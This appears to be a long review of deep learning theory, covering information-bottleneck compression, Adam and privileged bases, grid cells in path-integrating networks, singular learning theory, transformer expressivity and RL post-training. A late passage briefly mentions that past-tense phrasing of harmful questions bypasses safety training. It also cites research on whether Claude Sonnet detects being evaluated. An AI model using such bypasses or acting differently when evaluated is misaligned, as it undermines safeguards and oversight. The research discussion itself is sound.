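In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured both kinds of information during training and reported two phases. Hidden layers first gained information about the input and the answer (fitting), then lost information about the input (compression). They argued that compression explains why networks do well on new data, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples. In *Learning Is Forgetting* (2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues credit the two phases to the 2015 theory, which would mean the theory correctly predicted them before they were measured.

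The measurement was the weak point. The network had 12 inputs, seven hidden layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1. There were 4,096 equally likely input patterns. As long as no two patterns produce identical activations, a layer holds all 12 bits of information about the input, and this never changes. With continuous inputs, the true figure is generally infinite. To get a number that could vary, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin each activation fell into. The information about the input is then the entropy of the bins:

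I(T;X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of bin i.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues showed what this does to a single neuron h = tanh(wx) with a Gaussian input x. If w is 0.01, nearly all activations fall into the two middle bins, which gives 1 bit. At w = 1 they spread over all the bins and give about 4.9 bits, close to the maximum. At w = 10 many activations are close to −1 or 1, and the figure drops to about 2.0 bits. At w = 100 it is under 1.2. A weight that grows during training therefore produces fitting followed by compression, even though tanh is invertible and the neuron has lost no information.

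A ReLU neuron is flat on one side only. Half the inputs fall into the bin for zero, and the other half spread over more and more bins as w grows, so the measured information keeps rising. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the original experiment, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different method to estimate the information.

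They also tested the other two claims. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the steps, compressed just as much if they used tanh. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks did well on new data without compressing. The argument from randomness also had a gap. The reasoning was that random steps spread the weights as widely as a low training error allows, and that a layer then contains as little information as possible about its input. But that spread describes how the weights differ between training runs, so it doesn't show that a layer in any single run contains little information about its input.

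Defenders of the theory answered that better estimates would reveal compression in ReLU networks too. Saxe and colleagues replied that inaccurate estimates were not the problem, because they also found no compression in a linear network where they could calculate the information exactly, given an assumed amount of noise in the activations. The choice of noise or bins is arbitrary because the network contains neither. Another defence is that binned information measures the complexity of a representation, whatever the true information is. Saxe and colleagues accept that such a measure could be useful, but point out that its value can differ between two networks with identical outputs.

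Part of the original idea survived their tests. They trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered and 70 that contained only noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell. But the fall happened while the network was still learning from the useful inputs, so there was no separate compression phase.

The best evidence for two phases now comes from language models. Conklin and colleagues followed three OLMo 2 models through training. They scaled each activation vector to length 1 and divided it among a set of random directions, with larger shares for closer directions. Averaging the shares over many tokens gives a probability distribution, whose entropy they used in place of the entropy of the bins. In the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, information about the input rose early in training, then began to fall slowly as the loss levelled off. The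 model with 1 billion weights went through the first phase but never compressed much. Conklin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues, on when features emerge during pretraining, as fitting the same pattern.

Saturated tanh units cannot explain this result, since OLMo 2 does not use them. But the new estimate also blurs the activations, so the objection about arbitrary noise still applies. The result also matches the theory only partly. When Conklin and colleagues counted the last three or four tokens as the input, instead of one, the models lost information about the output as well, whereas the theory predicts that they keep it. Across 47 language models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with benchmark scores (r = 0.52), but the correlation doesn't show that compression causes good performance. Conklin and colleagues also didn't test whether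 randomness in training causes the compression. Two phases may well be common in large language models, but the 2017 explanation for them has little support.

### The optimiser

The residual stream of a transformer is a list of numbers, and the equations give no reason for any position in the list to be special. Every layer reads the stream h through a matrix A and writes to it through a matrix B. Suppose someone rotates the stream with a matrix R and adjusts the layers to match:

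h → Rh, A → ARᵀ, B → RB

The layers then compute ARᵀRh = Ah, as before, so the outputs don't change. Theorists therefore expected features to point in arbitrary directions. In a stream of 1,280 numbers, a feature of length 1 would typically contribute about 1/√1280, or 0.03, to each number.

In large transformers, however, Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates reached values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at least occasionally took extreme values.

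They measured the effect with kurtosis, which for numbers that average zero is

(average of x⁴) / (average of x²)²

The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector look like samples from a Gaussian distribution, with a kurtosis of 3. Concentrating the vector's length in a few coordinates raises the kurtosis. If one coordinate out of 1,280 held half of the squared length, the kurtosis would be about 320. The trained model's kurtosis values were far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Values that high show that the original axes are special, though a value of 3 would not have proved that they were ordinary.

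Elhage and colleagues then ruled out causes one at a time. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer, depends slightly on the choice of axes. They replaced it with a version that does not, and the extreme values remained. Rounding was another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers, but rotating the finished model, as in the equations above, barely changed its loss.

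The most informative experiment put a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers throughout training. The model learned just as well. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared when the researchers rotated the activations back into the layers' coordinates. The extreme values almost vanished when every read and write had a different rotation. The special axes therefore came from the coordinates in which the weights were stored, and they became pronounced only when all the layers shared those coordinates.

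That left Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers. For each weight i, Adam keeps a running average mᵢ of the gradient and a running average vᵢ of its square, and changes the weight by

−η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (10, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, but Adam moves both by about η, at 45° to the axes. If the coordinates had been rotated so that the gradient lay along one axis, Adam would have moved straight along the gradient. Its path depends on the choice of axes, while that of gradient descent does not. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model without it.

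Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran that test in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a transformer with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Training with SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the researchers chose a small model. Their result agrees with the toy experiments on attention sinks, where replacing Adam also removed very long residual vectors.

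This is strong evidence that Adam is responsible in small models, though it comes from one design and one dataset. Caples and Neuhaus do not explain how Adam's rescaling produces a few dominant coordinates. The same reasoning implies that Muon should not favour particular axes, because rotating a matrix of gradients rotates Muon's update in the same way. This would hold only partly if engineers trained some of the weights with Adam.

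Caples and Neuhaus defend the original theory, arguing that it describes the architecture correctly and only leaves out training. This seems fair. The equations prove that a transformer with no special axes could do everything a real one does, and the rotated models confirm it. To predict that trained transformers have no special axes, a theorist also has to assume that the optimiser treats all directions alike.

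### The training target

The dispute over grid cells concerns what a network is trained to output. Grid cells are neurons, discovered in rats in 2005, that fire when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position from its own movements. Starting in 2018, several groups reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration developed similar units.

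Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, derived when this should happen, and they expanded the work in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their network receives the animal's velocity and has to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location. Let P be a table of place-cell activity at every location, and g the activity of one hidden unit at those locations. The theory sets path integration aside and asks which g is best for reconstructing P:

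minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

where σ(g) penalises negative activity. Without the penalty, the best g is the leading eigenvector of PPᵀ, a table of how similar the place-cell activity is at each pair of locations. If the similarity depends only on how far apart the locations are and in which direction, the eigenvectors are waves, as they are for the months in word statistics.

The shape of the place cells' responses determines which waves are strongest. Sorscher and colleagues gave each cell a central bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. The strongest waves then all have about the same wavelength but can run in any direction, and without the penalty any mixture of them is equally good. The penalty favours three waves at 120° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. For the same average squared activity, this lattice has a minimum of −1.22, compared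 with −2 for the square lattice formed by two waves at right angles.

In their 2022 paper *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete examined how much this depends on the place cells. They trained over 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser and form of the output. A network passed the path-integration test if its average error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

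Most networks learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. No grid cells emerged when the output was a pair of coordinates, a distance and angle, or a set of place cells with plain Gaussian bumps. They did emerge when the target was a difference of softmaxes, in which the bump and its surround each add up to the same total and so cancel. The code used this target, but the published descriptions specified a bump and surround of equal height. With equal heights, the wider surround outweighs the bump, so the leading pattern is nearly uniform, and the networks trained this way had no grid cells.

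As the theory predicted, no lattices formed in these tests outside the range of bump and surround strengths that it allows. But inside that range, most networks should have formed lattices and did not. In a dense search of the range, only 1 run in 1,086 matched the scores obtained with softmaxes, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed scored poorly. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave the simulated place cells several bumps of varying width, as real place cells have. The networks still tracked position well, but the grid cells disappeared.

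Real grid cells come in several groups with different spacings, but almost every network produced a single spacing, set by the width of the bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that nobody would have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about them. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Ila Fiete said that the outputs had to meet "very specific, not physiological requirements".

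The researchers concentrated on settings that had worked before, so the 11,000 networks can't be used to estimate how likely a typical path integrator is to have grid cells. But those settings favoured grid cells, which makes it more significant that so few networks had them.

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already included the conditions the critics described. Their 2023 paper does list the surround and nonnegative activity as essential, and it shows that broad bumps without a surround give square lattices. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sorscher and colleagues also argued that softmax targets work across a range of widths, and that they provided new code that produced lattices from Gaussian bumps.

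Schaeffer and colleagues were not persuaded by the reply, which had tested widths from 11 to 13 cm. When they tried 8 to 20 cm, the grid cells proved fragile, even in networks of the same size. The new code used a more complicated network that randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. This network produced square lattices, which vanished when the critics switched off a smaller fraction of the units, although the network still tracked position. Their main objection was that the theory is about the target rather than path integration. Simple networks that receive no velocity signal can develop grid cells if they train on the same targets.

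Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, take a middle position. They don't think the need for particular settings refutes the theory, since the brain could use those settings. They regard the surround as a much bigger problem because experimenters have not observed it in real place cells. They also think path integration matters. In the theory's static problem, the lattices fall into two sets rotated 30° from each other, while real grid cells in the same group are aligned. Adding path integration aligns the lattices.

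Later models have produced several aligned groups of grid cells by combining path integration with nonnegative activity and a different measure of how well the code distinguishes locations. Schaeffer himself led one of these projects. It is less clear that such networks work like the brain. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most grid-like units damaged position tracking, but Dorrell and Whittington cite two later studies in which networks could track position without their grid cells. Units that responded in parallel bands seemed to track position instead.

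### Checks before applying a prediction to another network

These cases suggest some checks for anyone who wants to apply a derivation to a different network:

- **Activation function.** If the derivation uses a particular shape, such as a curve that flattens on both sides, retrain with another and measure again.
- **Optimiser.** An argument from symmetry needs a training rule with the same symmetry.
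- **Training target.** Calculate whether the predicted structure is already present in the correlations of the target. If it is, train a network on the same target without the task that supposedly explains the structure.
- **Measurement.** Vary the bins, noise or thresholds. A result that changes with them may describe the measurement more than the network.
- **Starting weights and random seeds.** Check that the starting scale lets features change at all, since the infinitely wide networks of kernel theory failed on this point. Then count how many runs show the structure, including the runs that don't.

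## How can theory guide the study of frontier models?

Theory cannot yet predict the internal mechanisms of a frontier model, but it can help researchers decide what to measure and which results to believe. Researchers disagree about how much effort this use of theory is worth.

### A physics to interpretability's biology

Simon and colleagues argue that the results on solvable networks, infinite width and scaling are the start of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. Like statistical mechanics, it would describe averages instead of tracking every weight. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is the psychology.

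They hope the physics can test four common assumptions of interpretability research:

- linearity, that features correspond to directions in activation space;
- locality, that a feature or circuit belongs to particular components;
- sparsity, that each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs;
- compositionality, that complex computations combine simpler modules.

A theory of training could show when each assumption holds. The linearity assumption, for example, doesn't follow from the task alone, since Rick Goldstein's hand-built transformer predicts the RRXOR source perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. If trained networks do represent beliefs linearly, the explanation has to involve how they learn.

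Simon and colleagues accept that the networks theorists understand are very primitive compared with language models, and that closing the gap will take considerable time. Meanwhile, they expect "local theories" of single parts of the training process to be useful. A good example is maximal update parameterization, which keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as a transformer gets wider, whereas under standard settings that rate falls. However, the derivation applies to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

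This is a thin practical record for such an ambitious programme. Engineers could find similar scaling rules by trial and error, and we can't learn what a network has learned from knowing a good learning rate for it. Much of the other work explains patterns that experimenters had already found. Learning mechanics is also meant to describe coarse statistics, so even a complete version might not identify the algorithm inside a particular model, which a safety auditor would want to know.

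Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing from a different part of physics, renormalisation, which is a family of methods for discarding fine detail while preserving large-scale behaviour. Interpretability has a similar problem of scale, because a "scientist" feature in a small dictionary can split into separate features for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. They want to put limits on how much the discarded detail can matter, but so far this is a research agenda.

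### Singular learning theory

Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. The theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with two weights, u and v, and the loss (u + v)². A change in u can cancel a change in v, so the loss is zero along a line. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip along that line, with an area proportional to ε^(1/2). If the loss were u² + v², those settings would form a disc with an area proportional to ε. In general, the volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A low λ means that the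 data constrain the weights only loosely. The local learning coefficient describes how this volume shrinks around one solution.

The theory describes an idealised learner that gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. This learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss. Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a λ that is higher by 10. The learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, then switches to the more accurate one. If the losses are equal, it prefers the solution with the lower λ.

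Real networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayes' rule, as Hoogland (2025) acknowledges in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The strategy is to derive predictions for an ideal Bayesian learner and test whether real networks follow them. Hoogland also argues that training data are the most important means of control, because they determine a model's internal structure, which determines its behaviour.

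In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether they could use the theory to choose which of two algorithms a small transformer learns. The network had to decide whether a string of round brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts of opening and closing brackets. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned. On the original data, most networks learned to compare counts, and the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

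Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for each solution. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for nesting but hardly affected it for counting. When the researchers added more of these strings, all 100 retrained networks learned to count. A second set of strings, meant to raise λ for counting, increased the average accuracy to 50%, so more networks had learned nesting, as predicted. However, these strings had lowered λ for both solutions, and more for nesting, instead of raising it for counting.

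The result is impressive because both rules give the same answer on every string the researchers added, so the labels could not have favoured either rule. But Wang and Murfet already knew both algorithms from earlier experiments, so the theory helped them choose between the two rather than derive either one.

### Study training, or do without a theory?

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers cannot properly explain a mechanism without studying how it developed. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of input. These neurons looked like a promising place to start interpreting networks, but later experiments showed that they harmed performance, and another study traced them to an early stage of training. Someone who examined only the finished network could easily assume that these neurons help it perform well.

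One proposal is to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Companies already predict the loss of large models from smaller ones. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict most other properties, including internal structure.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on how a transformer adds numbers modulo 113, has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind gave it up for work with measurable results on current models. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only if those fail. Nanda cites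 Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being evaluated, in which steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) worked better than more complex methods. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, because competition will push companies to deploy very capable systems before anyone can understand them deeply.

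The pragmatic position is mainly about priorities, and it still leaves a need for theory. Even using a method as simple as a linear probe depends on the linearity assumption. One reader replied to the post that it is almost impossible to foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a reason to support some theory, but it doesn't help in deciding which.

Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary but point out that they fail easily. Further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and asking a harmful question in the past tense can get around it. These failures show that fixes applied after training are fragile, but not that a theory of training would lead to better fixes.

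### Seven theories of what transformers can do

Other theories are meant to predict which tasks a transformer can perform. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven of them on a shared set of tasks. The comparison tests only abilities, so a correct prediction doesn't confirm any particular mechanism. Only one of the seven, Sensitivity, concerns which solutions training can find, while the others concern what a network could compute with the right weights.

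In the first of three tests, the researchers trained small transformers on inputs of up to 256 items. In the second, they trained others on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on longer ones. In the third, they gave five pretrained language models inputs of up to 128 items with reasoning switched off. The table shows how many predictions were correct.

| Theory | Main idea | Small networks | Longer inputs | Language models |
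|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each attention head reads one earlier token | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | shallow circuits of simple logic gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | the same circuits with gates that can count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | programs that count earlier tokens | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | machines that exchange messages in rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
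| BAPO | limited information passes from earlier to later tokens | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | a task is hard if changing single inputs often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

No theory fits all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were more reliable than predictions that it is easy. In the first test, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. "Easy" often means only that someone could set the weights by hand to solve the task, or that the theory does not rule it out, so training may still fail. For the language models, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 11 of 69 "easy" ones. But the language models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so calling every task hard would have beaten all seven theories.

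A theory can also predict a failure correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Several theories predict that parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is hard because the idealised transformers they describe cannot compute it at every length. But the small transformers failed even on strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256. After training on 65,536 examples, the networks got 50 to 59% of a sample of those examples right. The failure therefore seems to come from training rather than from a limit on what transformers can represent.

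Pretrained models also behaved differently from small transformers. On long inputs, they could not reliably look up the item at a given position or tell whether most bits were 1s, although small transformers learned to do both. They could tell whether a particular connection appeared in a list, which small transformers did not learn when they received only the final answer as feedback. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization, training data, post-training and learning many tasks at once may all contribute to such differences.

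With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the longest inputs tested. All seven theories describe a single pass through the network, so they do not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps. This version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer models.

### From the tested models to frontier systems

Most of the exact derivations concern networks with one or two layers, and most tests on pretrained language models have used models with fewer than ten billion weights. Size may be the easiest difference from frontier models to handle, because researchers can measure how a structure changes across several sizes and extrapolate. Other differences change what the theory has to describe.

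Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A slight change in the activations can change which experts the router chooses. Gradient-flow calculations normally assume that the output changes smoothly with all the weights, so theorists would have to extend them to cover the router.

Frontier models also go through further training after pretraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a routine part of this stage. The model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If p(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) its reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

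Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

In practice, the model estimates this sum from the answers it happens to produce. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model produces 16 answers, the chance that any of them is right is only 0.16%. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simplified setting and concluded that success depends on whether the original model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

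This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens mechanisms that pretraining has already produced. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports some evidence of this in Qwen models, using feature dictionaries fitted jointly to the original and retrained models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, created many new features and erased others, while reinforcement learning left most of the original features in place. These results are subject to the known weaknesses of feature dictionaries, and they were observed rather than derived from a theory.

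*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a theory of post-training. It uses a neural tangent kernel measured on the network to calculate how a training step on some answers changes the probabilities of others, and it proposes a "classifier-first" form of reinforcement learning based on this analysis. However, the calculation describes changes in the output and does not predict which features or circuits will change. Kernel methods work best when features hardly change, so post-training could be easier to analyse than pretraining if reinforcement learning leaves most features intact.

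Secrecy is a separate problem. Applying the co-occurrence theory requires word counts, and experiments in singular learning theory require both the weights and samples of the training data. Companies keep these private for most of their leading models. Altabaa and colleagues could include GPT-5 in their comparison because they needed only its answers. Only the company's staff and outsiders it gives access to can test a prediction about a closed model's internal mechanisms.

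### What theory can do now

A language model has far more internal quantities than anyone can examine, so a theory can be useful just by suggesting what to look for. Greenspan and colleagues cite the example of sparse autoencoders. These grew out of a hypothesis about features, which researchers first tested in a toy network. In a narrower case, a derivation for one-layer transformers led researchers to compare attention logits in OLMo and find a previously unreported regularity.

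Researchers also need a baseline to know whether a finding is surprising. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which untrained networks yielded plausible interpretations from sparse autoencoders and from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. A plausible interpretation of a trained model is therefore weak evidence unless it is clearly better than an interpretation of a network with random weights. Theory can sometimes provide the baseline without an experiment, as it does for the average overlap between random directions.

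Researchers can also check a measuring tool on a case where the answer is known. Ji and colleagues did this for singular learning theory by studying how the language model Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets. They first used interventions to identify which 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers carry out the task. Removing the part of the activations that tracks open brackets lowered accuracy from 61% to 15%, whereas removing random parts of the same size hardly affected it.

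They then tested whether the components that mattered most for the task were the ones whose weights the task constrained most tightly. In the final model, the rank correlation between importance and constraint was 0.64. During training, changes in a related measure, the average curvature of the loss, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, between each component's curvature and the typical importance of components across the whole model, so most of the agreement reflected a trend that all the components shared. On brackets in natural text, the correlation for the final model fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

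The check also exposed a fault in the standard method of estimating the learning coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones. In Pythia-1B, the method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The samples were therefore too far from the trained weights to measure the local region that the theory describes.

Finally, theory can suggest changes to training. In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet estimated how the weight given to each token in the training text would affect each attention head in a two-layer transformer with three million parameters. They identified a group of tokens linked to the induction circuit, many of them in repeated phrases, and then trained new networks in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads hardly formed when the tokens had zero weight. They formed earlier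 when the weight was doubled or quadrupled, and the networks with quadruple weight often ended up with three induction heads instead of one or two.

Anyone who knows how induction heads work could have guessed the direction of this effect, so the bracket experiment is a stronger test of the theory. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that the earlier evidence for this kind of measurement came from very small language models. Ji and colleagues cite later work that applied related methods to models with up to nine billion weights. But using such measurements to redesign a frontier model's training would require expensive new training runs and access to its training data, so for now only its developers could try it.
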